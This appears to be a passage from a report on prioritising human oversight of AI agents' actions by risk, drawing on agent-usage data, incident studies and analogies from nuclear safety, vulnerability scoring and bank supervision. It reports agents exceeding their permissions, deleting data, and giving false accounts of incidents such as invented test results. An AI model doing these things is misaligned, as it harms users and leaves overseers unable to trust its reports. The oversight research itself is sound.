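When a category is this rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort its measured share. Suppose 0.3% of calls are irreversible, and Claude recognises 90% of them but mislabels one in 200 reversible calls. The measured share would be 0.77%, and about two-thirds of the calls labelled irreversible would be reversible. If Claude instead missed half the irreversible calls and made no other errors, a measured share of 0.8% would mean a true share of 1.6%. Anthropic validated its labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the sampled calls by hand.

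Many of the calls may also have had no real effect. Anthropic cannot tell whether a cryptocurrency trade went through, or whether a data theft took place in a test environment. Removing the simulated actions would probably lower the measured risk of the most alarming clusters. It could raise or lower the 0.8% figure, depending on whether irreversible actions are more common in tests than in real use.

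The cluster averages can hide dangerous calls. The cryptocurrency cluster has a mean risk of only 2.2, half that of retrieving medical records, even though a completed cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed. The mean would be 2.2 if every call scored about 2, but also if 85% of the calls looked up prices and scored 1 while the other 15% placed orders and scored 9. In the second case, a reviewer would want to see all of the orders and none of the price checks, but couldn't tell from the average that they differ.

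To protect privacy, Anthropic's system excludes any cluster with too few distinct calls or too few customers. This removes the kind of case that matters most for a heavy tail, such as a single customer whose agent controls industrial equipment. An empty corner on the chart of risk and autonomy is therefore weak evidence that no agents operate there.

Anthropic counted tool calls, which makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would if it had counted tasks. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably clustered, so many long tasks may have none while others have several. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, and no other field for more than a few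 percent. The share of irreversible calls might be quite different for agents that handle sales or insurance claims.

The sample contains separate calls, so Anthropic could not reconstruct how actions combine. Reading a customer list and sending an email may each look harmless, even if together they leak the list. Anthropic also saw only agents built on its own models, and it could not see checks that customers run later in their own systems. An email that looks irreversible from the API may wait in a queue until an employee approves it.

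The data are also from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents' work has changed since. In a later report on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated the value of tasks by comparing them with freelance job postings. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25% over that period. This is a reason not to assume that the stakes have stayed the same, although a task's value doesn't measure how much harm a mistake in it would do.

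### Stein's catalogue of agent tools

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, studied what agents can do by cataloguing tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers package these tools in small programs called MCP servers. Stein found 19,388 working servers on public sites and used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort their tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

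Action tools were 36% of the published tools but about 65% of downloads, up from 27% at the start of the period. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Among servers published by registered companies, action tools' share of downloads rose even more, from 21% to 71%.

This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because most uses of an action tool, such as editing a file or clicking a link in a browser, are easy to undo. The share of action tools therefore shows how often agents have the means to change things, but it is a poor measure of how often a change is serious.

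To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET surveys workers on how much their decisions usually affect other people or their employer's reputation or finances, and uses the answers to score each occupation from 0 to 100. Stein counted occupations scoring below 50 as low-stakes and those scoring above 75 as high-stakes. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration, and relatively few supported high-stakes ones. Finance was the main exception, with far more action tools than its stakes would predict.

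These scores rate people's jobs, so they are a crude measure of the stakes of an agent's actions. A systems administrator's job is medium-stakes on average, but one wrong command can delete a company's database. The scores can also overstate the stakes. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the work. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. If most of the risk is in a few actions within each job, a score for the whole job will miss it.

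Stein tested the model's labels by asking 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning to classify 100 items each without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on whether a tool was for perception, reasoning or action. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7. The label for general-purpose tools was much less reliable, with 72% agreement and a kappa of 0.3, although these tools account for most of the trend. They are also the hardest to rate by risk, because an agent can use the same browser tool to read the news or buy a car.

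Downloads are only a rough guide to use. A download shows that someone installed a server, but an agent may then call it many times or never. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download counts, and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A server with nine tools for reading a calendar and one for deleting it would count as 90% perception, even if agents used only the deletion tool. The counts also omit many servers that run remotely or that companies keep private. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

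The catalogue is more useful as an early warning. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein used it to track payment tools. The number of servers that could carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse. This 34-fold increase was close to the 36-fold growth in the total number of tools in the catalogue, so payments probably did not become a larger part of what agents can do. A regulator might still worry about the absolute number, since the losses from wrong payments depend on how many agents can make them.

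### From rare actions to a share of harm

Anthropic's data are fairly good evidence that irreversible actions were a small minority of the calls on its platform. Even if the true share were several times 0.8%, such actions would still be rare. Stein's data are consistent with this but add little evidence, because nobody knows how often agents call the tools.

The share of expected harm that comes from irreversible actions depends on how much more harmful they are, on average, than reversible ones, which neither study measured. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, they account for half of the expected harm when their average expected harm is 124 times that of reversible actions, and for 90% when it is about 1,100 times. In the 1,000-action example, it is 10,000 times. A ratio that large is plausible for supplier payments but less plausible for emails to customers, most of which would cause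 only mild embarrassment if they were wrong.

Irreversibility is also an imperfect measure of impact. Retrieving medical records was among the riskiest clusters in Anthropic's table because the wrong person might see them, but a classifier may well label it reversible because it changes nothing. If such reversible actions cause much of the harm, the 0.8% would account for less of it than the example suggests.

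### Studies that record outcomes

The closest thing to a measurement of harm in ordinary use comes from coding agents. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. The language model GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer wanted and the developer objected. It found 16,118 and graded the damage in each.

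In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort or lost trust. Another 8.4% caused easily reversed damage to the code or another system. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted work the developer had not yet saved to it.

Tang and colleagues did not estimate costs, but their counts show how much depends on them. The costs in this table are invented:

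| Outcome | Episodes | Cost per episode | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort or trust only | 14,587 | $5 | $72,935 |
| Damage, easily reversed | 1,361 | $50 | $68,050 |
| Damage, hard to reverse (low estimate) | 11 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Damage, hard to reverse (high estimate) | 11 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |

The 11 worst episodes account for 7% of the total cost under the low estimate and 89% under the high estimate. They would account for half if each cost about $12,800. Losing an afternoon's work would cost much less than that, and losing a company's customer data could cost far more. So the best available record of outcomes is consistent with both a high and a low concentration of harm.

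The count of 11 is uncertain. The model's severity grades matched the experts' in only 64% of a test sample, and misgrading one episode in every 1,500 would be enough to double the count or reduce it to zero. The count also excludes damage that the developer never noticed and damage that the developer repaired without complaining to the agent.

These episodes also took place under supervision, so they measure the harm that remained after oversight, not the risk before it. Tang and colleagues warn against treating the low rate of damage as proof that agents are safe. In 91% of the cases where the logs showed how a problem ended, the developer had needed to object. Command-line agents, which tend to work with less supervision, affected external systems in about 8% of their damaging episodes, compared with under 2% for agents inside a code editor.

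These data offer some encouragement for targeted oversight. Three-quarters of the easily reversed damage was to the code or the task at hand, compared with only one of the 11 serious episodes. Five of the serious episodes affected external systems and four affected the wider project. Most involved an agent exceeding its explicit permissions, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation. A reviewer could have identified a release in advance as something to check, but faulty lines of code are hard to tell apart from the rest.

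Serious problems make up a much larger share of collections of reported incidents with the same kind of agent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 incidents with coding agents, or 60%, as high or critical in severity, and 48 of them involved financial loss. This share is so much higher than Tang and colleagues' 0.07% mostly because people seldom report minor problems, such as losing ten minutes of work. The severity scales also differ.

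Incident collections differ on what share of harmful incidents involve attackers. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents that harmed someone outside a test or demonstration. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 184 records with real harm, of which 92 were attacks and 87 were failures that no attacker had triggered. Their registry is broader and includes cases in which the AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Neither source weights incidents by loss, so Nagaraj and Lee could still be right that attackers cause most of the extreme losses. But a company that prepared only for attacks would be unprepared for many of the harmful incidents reported.

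Kumar and colleagues had planned a field for financial losses, but so few sources gave a figure that they left the field out of the analysis. Like other incident databases, the registry does not count the actions that went well, so the researchers warn against treating the share of records with real harm as a failure rate.

Agents' own accounts are a poor substitute for records of what happened. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the cases where the agent's reaction was described, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 11% gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. A company that relied on its agents' summaries to measure harm would miss most such cases.

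Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by rebuilding reported incidents offline and using ordinary code to check the state of the system after each run. They built a matched version of each incident without the hazard blamed for it. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database. In the rebuilt version, the agent has to fix a bug in a project whose tests use the live database, so running the tests erases its data. Current models erased the data in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, none of the 15 runs lost data. Across all the replications, agents built on five models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, and in at most 1% without it.

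Running tests is one of a coding agent's most routine actions, and someone who labelled actions by type would probably count it among the harmless 99%. The danger in the experiment came from a setting elsewhere in the project. The experiment gives a failure rate for projects with that setting, but estimating a rate for agents in general would require knowing how many projects have a similar setting, and nobody has counted them.

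## What have other fields learned from ranking oversight by risk?

Nuclear engineers, software security teams and bank supervisors also have more to check than they have time for. They were ranking their work by risk before AI agents came into wide use, and they have longer records of the results.

### Nuclear power

A nuclear plant has thousands of pumps, valves and switches, but serious accidents are too rare to show which of them matter most. Engineers therefore build a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often individual parts fail and which combinations of failures would cause an accident. One of its main results is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor's fuel. A common goal is fewer than one such accident in 10,000 years.

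What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* describes two measures that engineers take from the model to rank the parts. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is roughly the share of the total risk that involves the part's failure. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is how many times higher the risk would be without the part. If R is the plant's risk, R₀ is the risk if the part never failed, and R₁ is the risk if it were certain to fail, then

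FV = (R − R₀) / R and RAW = R₁ / R.

Under the usual US thresholds, a part is a candidate for the important group if its FV is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2.

A component can have a low FV and a high RAW. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 times, and accidents that involve its failure make up 0.4% of the plant's risk. Its FV is 0.004, below the threshold. But if the valve were certain to fail, those accidents would be 1,000 times as frequent, so its RAW is about 5. The valve adds little risk because it is reliable, and good maintenance may be the reason. If the plant cut back on maintenance because of the low FV, the valve could become less reliable.

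The same can happen with agents. In the version of the 1,000-action example where a verified list of account numbers makes payment errors very rare, the eight payments account for 45% of an expected harm of about $90. The company might therefore decide that they need no more attention than the routine actions. But if one payment were certain to fail, the expected harm would be about 560 times as high, while a routine action certain to fail would raise it by less than 6%. The company should keep checking that the list is correct, even though payments rarely go wrong.

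Neither measure directly shows how much of the risk the top 1% of parts account for. An accident that requires two pumps to fail counts towards the FV of both, so the FVs of all the parts can add up to more than 100%. To find a group's share, engineers have to recalculate the risk for the whole group at once.

In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let operators relax some requirements on the basis of such rankings. The rule is 10 CFR 50.69, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*. Older rules classify parts as safety-related or not, mainly by whether the plant relies on them in a fixed set of accidents. The new rule adds a second classification by how much the part's function matters to safety, which gives four classes:

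| | High safety significance | Low safety significance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety-related under the older rules | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| Not safety-related | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

Most of the savings come from RISC-3 parts, which operators can exempt from many "special treatment" requirements, such as the nuclear quality-assurance programme. NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* defines these requirements as those that go beyond normal industrial practice. The ranking can also reveal important parts that the older rules did not treat as safety-related (RISC-2), and operators have to ensure these perform as the model assumes.

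The rule has several protections against a bad ranking. Operators must classify whole systems, so they can't pick out only the parts they would like to exempt. Other experts must review the risk model, and a panel that includes specialists in plant operation and design decides the classes. Because some dangers are hard to put a probability on, the plant must also keep several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth. The operator must show that relaxing the requirements would make accidents only slightly more frequent. It must also review the classification at least once every two refuelling outages, usually every three or four years.

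Operators also have to keep testing the RISC-3 parts. If the parts' failure rate nears or exceeds what the safety analysis allowed for, the operator has to reclassify them or treat them differently. A company that stopped checking its agents' routine actions altogether would get no such warning.

It is hard to tell how much the ranking has improved safety. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reports 20 years of improvement in worker safety, public safety and reliability. It credits the NRC's focus on risk, but also a stronger safety culture, the NRC's independence and the industry's own excellence organisation. Ranking may therefore have helped a lot, or it may mostly have saved money without doing harm.

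### Software vulnerabilities

Security teams face a problem more like overseeing agents, because their list of things to check is very long and grows every day. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of attacks between July 2016 and December 2022 on only 6.4% of published security flaws (12,243 of 192,035). It also cites research showing that a typical company fixes only about 15.5% of its open flaws in a month.

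Many companies decide which software flaws to fix first by using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It is a machine-learning model trained on records of past attacks, and uses information such as the flaw's age, the software's vendor and whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new EPSS scores daily.

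Jacobs and colleagues compare strategies for fixing flaws by three measures:

- Effort is the share of all flaws that the strategy would fix.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it would fix.
- Efficiency is the share of the fixed flaws that attackers exploit.

Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, gives the most recent comparison by the developers of EPSS:

| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
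| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

Of roughly 239,000 flaws, the first strategy would fix about 121,000 and the second about 14,000. A fifth version of EPSS followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 on a measure of ranking accuracy, up from 0.514 for the fourth version. On this measure, random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

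An independent test was less favourable. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ranked newly published flaws by each score 30 days after publication and selected the top 5%. They counted how many of the selected flaws the US government added to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS selected 16 of the 40 that the government later added, and CVSS selected 5. For the first quarter of 2026, EPSS selected 3 of 11, and CVSS selected 4. In both periods, more than half of the exploited flaws were in neither selection.

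The coverage is probably lower because this was a harder test. The developers' figures include old flaws that attackers have been using for years, while Martinuz and Ceravolo excluded any flaw already in the catalogue. The catalogue is also a much narrower record of attacks, with only 1,513 flaws according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), while the developers of EPSS see attempts to exploit about 12,000 every month. So EPSS appears to be good at identifying which flaws attackers will keep using, but only moderately good at predicting which ones they will use next. A ranking of agents' actions may have the same weakness with new kinds of failure.

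CVSS did badly partly because its scale is too coarse. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws selected by CVSS score came from a larger group tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to choose from that group by publication date. Even the best possible choice would have included only 9 of the 40 exploited flaws. A company that gives every payment by its agents the highest rating will have the same problem once there are more payments than its reviewers can check.

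Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws they studied ever scored above 50% before the government listed them. This would be a serious problem for a company that waits for a score of 50%, but a flaw can rank near the top with a much lower score. One flaw in Martinuz and Ceravolo's data had an EPSS score of 3.5% a week after publication, which put it in the top 5%. By day 30 its score had risen to 63.8%, and the government listed it in March 2026. Meanwhile, its CVSS score in their data had fallen from 9.9 to 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS selection.

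Re-ranking can also change how much work a given EPSS threshold implies. Empirical Security's *EPSS: Effort vs Coverage* describes such a change when the developers added attacks by malware to the data for the fourth version. A company with a fixed number of reviewers may therefore do better to review the top of the list each day than to review everything above a fixed threshold.

The records used to train EPSS have gaps. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the sensors mostly monitor public-facing networks and detect only the attacks they have been programmed to recognise. They are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment, so a low score for a vulnerability in those systems may only reflect a lack of monitoring.

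EPSS also leaves out how much damage an attack would do, and coverage and efficiency count every exploited flaw equally, which would be misleading for agents. In the original 1,000-action example, reviewing the eight payments takes 0.8% of the effort, covers 0.8% of the expected errors and has an efficiency of 1%, which is no better than picking eight actions at random. Yet the payments account for 98.8% of the expected harm. Measures adapted to agents should therefore weight errors by the harm they would cause.

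All of these comparisons work out what each strategy would have fixed. None of them shows whether companies that follow EPSS suffer fewer break-ins.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The Federal Reserve supervises large US banks more strictly than small ones because a large bank's failure can do more damage. A 2018 law raised the main threshold for stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets, with some exceptions (DLA Piper, 2023). Silicon Valley Bank had more than $200 billion in assets when it failed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn $40 billion the day before, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion.

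The Federal Reserve published a review seven weeks later. Its *Executive Summary* blames the bank's managers for failing to manage its risks, and supervisors for underestimating the problems and then being slow to make the bank fix them. The last of the four causes it lists is the Fed's "tailoring" of its rules to the size of banks after the 2018 law.

SVB roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and its supervision did not keep up. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review, supervisors rated its liquidity (its ability to repay depositors who withdraw their money) as strong after limited checks designed for smaller banks. When higher standards began to apply to SVB in 2021, the rules gave it a long transition period, and the new supervisory team needed a long time to make its first assessments.

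Size was also a poor measure of how likely the bank was to fail. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) points to its concentrated customer base, uninsured deposits and heavy investment in long-term securities, none of which are included in a ranking by assets alone. Uninsured depositors have a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and long-term securities lose value when interest rates rise.

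But supervisors had noticed many of the problems. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. The review itself says that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", but that they would have made the bank more resilient.

Critics dispute the role of the 2018 law in SVB's failure. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* instead blames inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who later became its head of supervision, objected that one board member had produced the Fed's report and that the others had not reviewed it before publication, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*. Under Bowman, the Fed hired the consulting firm Starling Trust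 Sciences to investigate again. In its initial findings in September 2026, the firm blamed risk aversion and diffuse decision-making among supervisors and rejected deregulation as a cause, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

The new findings have their own weaknesses. Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that they mostly assess three earlier government reviews. Senators on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) point out in a letter to Bowman that Bowman voted for the 2019 deregulation, and that the firm appears to have close ties to the official who designed it.

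In both accounts, supervisors knew about serious problems and did too little. The accounts differ mainly on why. One failure can't show that the lighter tier was the cause, especially since many other banks in that tier survived. The case is better evidence that a bank can outgrow its tier faster than its supervisors respond, and that finding a problem doesn't help if nobody makes the bank fix it.

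### What AI agents have in common with these fields

Ranking works best when the items stay the same, people record outcomes, and someone updates the ranking regularly. With AI agents, the items stay only partly the same and people rarely record outcomes, but updating the ranking regularly should be easy.

A valve does the same job for years, and a published flaw stays the same even as attackers' interest in it changes. An agent's tools may also stay the same, but the model that uses them and the systems around them can change within weeks. For example, running a project's tests is harmless until someone connects them to a live database. Companies could partly address this by ranking an action together with its setting, such as "run tests with access to live data". They could also treat a new model as a reason to review the ranking, as the nuclear rule does with a change to the plant.

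Outcome data for agents are scarce, but the nuclear example suggests that companies can measure smaller failures and combine their rates instead of waiting for disasters. If 1% of an agent's payments have a wrong account number, and the payment system fails to reject 5% of those, about one payment in 2,000 goes to the wrong account. Both rates are much easier to measure than the combined rate. The calculation could be badly wrong if the two failures have a common cause, such as an error in a supplier list that both the agent and the payment system use. This is why the nuclear rule requires operators to consider common causes.

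Companies could also pool their records, as the organisations that supply data to EPSS do. A thousand similar companies would together see about as many failed payments in a day as one of them sees in almost three years. To pool records, they would have to describe actions in the same way. Agents' actions lack the standard identifiers that published software flaws have, but companies that use the same published tool could at least compare its failures.

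Updating the ranking should be much easier for agents than for nuclear plants, because software can log every action and recalculate the scores each night. But if the logs record only what the agent did, and not whether the action went wrong, the new ranking will be based on the same guesses about failure rates as the old one.

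## How much oversight should each action get?

A ranking shows which actions to check first. How far down the list to go and how long to spend on each action depend on the time and money a review takes and how much harm it prevents.

### The break-even rule

A review prevents a loss only if the action would have gone wrong and the reviewer notices. The harm it averts on average is therefore the probability of error (p) times the loss (L) times the catch rate (c), which is the share of errors that the reviewer stops, or one minus the miss rate. If a review costs k, it is worth doing when

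p × L × c > k.

The cost includes the reviewer's time and any delay to the agent's work. Foster describes the same trade-off without the formula, weighing the interruption to a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone.

Suppose that reviewers in the 1,000-action example catch 80% of errors, and that each review costs $2 (two minutes at $60 an hour). If an action has a 1% chance of error, reviewing it is worth the cost when an error would lose more than $2 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $250. A routine error costs $5 and a payment error costs $50,000, so review is clearly worthwhile for payments and clearly not for routine actions.

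| Actions reviewed | Catch rate | Cost of review | Harm averted | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 8 payments | 80% | $16 | $3,200 | $3,184 |
| The 992 routine actions | 80% | $1,984 | $40 | −$1,944 |
| All 1,000 | 80% | $2,000 | $3,240 | $1,240 |
| All 1,000 | 40% | $2,000 | $1,620 | −$380 |

In the last row, the extra load halves the catch rate, so reviewing everything averts only about half as much harm as reviewing the eight payments. A much smaller decline would also make full review the worse choice. Because the routine actions carry so little harm, the catch rate must stay above 79% for reviewing all 1,000 actions to avert more harm than reviewing the eight payments.

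The rule also gives the probability of error at which a review breaks even. A payment is worth reviewing if its chance of error is above one in 20,000, while a routine action is worth reviewing only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. Even if only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, a $2 review averts $4 of expected harm.

The rule should be applied to each type of action separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for all of an agent's actions together: review everything if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review nothing. In the example, the average expected harm is $4.05, so this version means reviewing all 1,000 actions. Even if reviewers caught every error, that would save only $2,050 after costs, compared with $3,984 for reviewing just the payments.

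The same work adds that errors can spread. An agent that misreads a price list may then send 50 wrong quotes, and if nobody reviews the quotes either, the first error does more damage. Let h be the expected harm of an action before any spreading and β the speed at which errors spread through unreviewed actions. If h is below k, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

a* = (k − h) / (2βh), up to a maximum of 1.

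Under the work's illustrative parameters, an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review would take 78% of its actions without review. A person would review the rest, even though each review costs more than the direct harm it could prevent. L in the break-even rule should therefore include the later errors that an action could cause.

The rule so far also ignores harmless actions that the reviewer stops by mistake. If the false alarm rate is f and each false alarm costs D, a review is worth doing when

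p × L × c > k + (1 − p) × f × D.

False alarms can be common. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. With the display that helped them catch the most dangerous requests, the volunteers also rejected 14% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if a wrongly stopped action costs $15 in delay, the break-even loss in the example rises from $250 to about $510, which is still far below the payments.

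### Ranking by harm averted per minute

When reviewers have a fixed amount of time, the actions at the top of the list should be the ones where a minute of review averts the most harm. These may not be the riskiest actions. If a review takes t minutes, the harm averted per minute is p × L × c / t. Here are some invented figures for one day's work:

| Action | Number | Expected harm each | Catch rate | Minutes each | Harm averted per minute |
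| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running an unfamiliar script | 2 | $1,000 | 10% | 20 | $5 |
| Supplier payment | 8 | $500 | 80% | 2 | $200 |
| Email to a customer list | 10 | $60 | 90% | 1 | $54 |
| Routine edit | 980 | $0.05 | 80% | 2 | $0.02 |

The scripts are the riskiest actions, but each takes 20 minutes to read and the reviewer usually misses the problem. If a reviewer with half an hour started with the riskiest actions, they would check one script and five payments and avert $2,100 of harm. If they started with the actions where review averts the most harm per minute, they would check all of the payments and emails in 26 minutes and avert $3,740.

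The budget determines how far down the list the reviewer gets. With 20 minutes, the reviewer can check the payments and four of the emails, and the last minute averts $54. With 66 minutes, the reviewer can also check the scripts, and the last minute averts $5. If reviewers cost $1 a minute, the company should pay for the full 66 minutes but not for reviews of routine edits. If it can't get the extra time, it should leave the scripts unreviewed, though their risk may be a reason to restrict them in another way.

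Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a Python setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code inside the script run. Someone who answers hundreds of such requests in a session learns little from each, and may well choose to always allow them.

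A better display can raise the catch rate, but it may take longer to read. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, with 20 people using each and half of the requests violating the user's instructions:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests caught | Harmless requests stopped | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
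| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall effect summarised | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Using the summary instead of the short description for all eight payments would take just over two more minutes in total and prevent about $1,230 more harm. But if a company has far more payments than its reviewers can check, the short description would prevent about a fifth more harm, because it allows twice as many checks. In an hour, a reviewer could check about 220 payments with the short description and stop 45% of the errors in them, or about 108 with the summary and stop 76%.

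In this experiment, providing more information worked much better than providing a bare description. It is less certain that the summary worked better than the log. The adjusted rate of dangerous approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

### Scores, thresholds and deferral

The break-even rule needs a probability of error for each action, but a company may have only a rough score from a classifier or from the agent itself. Selective classification is the study of systems that decide some cases themselves and pass on the rest. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to neural networks, and the underlying rule for when to reject a case goes back to earlier work by Chow. A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself, and its selective risk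 is the error rate among those cases. With a good score, passing on the least certain cases reduces coverage a little and selective risk a lot.

The threshold for escalating an action to a person should depend on how harmful it is to allow a bad action compared with escalating a safe one. Turan built a guard that scores each action of a coding agent from 0 to 100 and either allows it or escalates it. Turan's cost table assigns 1 to escalating a safe action, 5 to allowing one that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. It also assigns 1 to escalating an action that should be blocked, for the person's time. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, these values imply escalating it when the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. If it is either safe or needs approval, the threshold is about a 17% chance that it needs approval.

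Turan tested the guard on 125 hand-labelled actions, chosen mainly because they were hard. They included disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that looked alarming. The guard could avoid missing dangerous actions only by stopping nearly all the safe ones, so the cheapest policy was to escalate almost everything.

This result is partly due to the mix of actions, since two-thirds of the 125 needed approval or blocking. In a batch with 992 safe actions and eight that should be blocked, escalating everything would incur a penalty of 1,000 on Turan's scale, while allowing everything would incur only 400. A threshold chosen on a test set with many dangerous actions can therefore be much too strict in ordinary use.

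The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model play three raters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. Their agreement on the 125 actions, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.52. The pragmatic rater called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan denies, based on this result, that there is any ground truth about risk. But much of the disagreement was over how much risk to accept, and people who disagree about that may still agree on what an action could destroy. Asking raters to estimate the probability of harm and the size of the loss separately, and letting the company decide how much risk to accept, might reduce the disagreement. Three human raters could agree more or less than one model playing three roles.

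Selective classification considers only how likely the system is to be wrong. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced under that name in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also considers whether the person would do better. In the standard version, a gate g(x) gives the probability that the AI system decides case x, and training minimises the expected value of

g(x) × [AI is wrong] + (1 − g(x)) × [person is wrong],

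where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If the AI system is right 60% of the time on some kind of case and the person is right 55% of the time, the gate should keep the case, however uncertain the system is. This is the same reasoning that put the unfamiliar scripts low on the list. Later work by Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) adds unequal costs and a limit on how many cases each person can take.

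The quality of the score can matter more than the accuracy of the agent. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, for example whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence, and answers below a confidence threshold counted as going to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

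R = C × A + (1 − C) × H,

where C is the coverage, A is the accuracy of the answers accepted without review, and H is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that H was 90%, so they did not measure how well people review.

The thresholds were chosen on half of the cases, with a target of 81% reliability to leave a margin. A system passed if results on the other half showed with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to pass, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its errors better. If cases were picked for review at random, either system would need review of almost half of all cases to reach 81%.

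Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers got only 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4 would need them to get 81% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence ratings took only five values, and no threshold between them met the target, so it passed only when every case went to a person. The tied CVSS scores for software flaws caused a similar problem. Coarse scales also make comparisons at a single target unreliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better score than the equally accurate MiniMax M3, but needed almost twice as much review because its nearest available threshold overshot the target.

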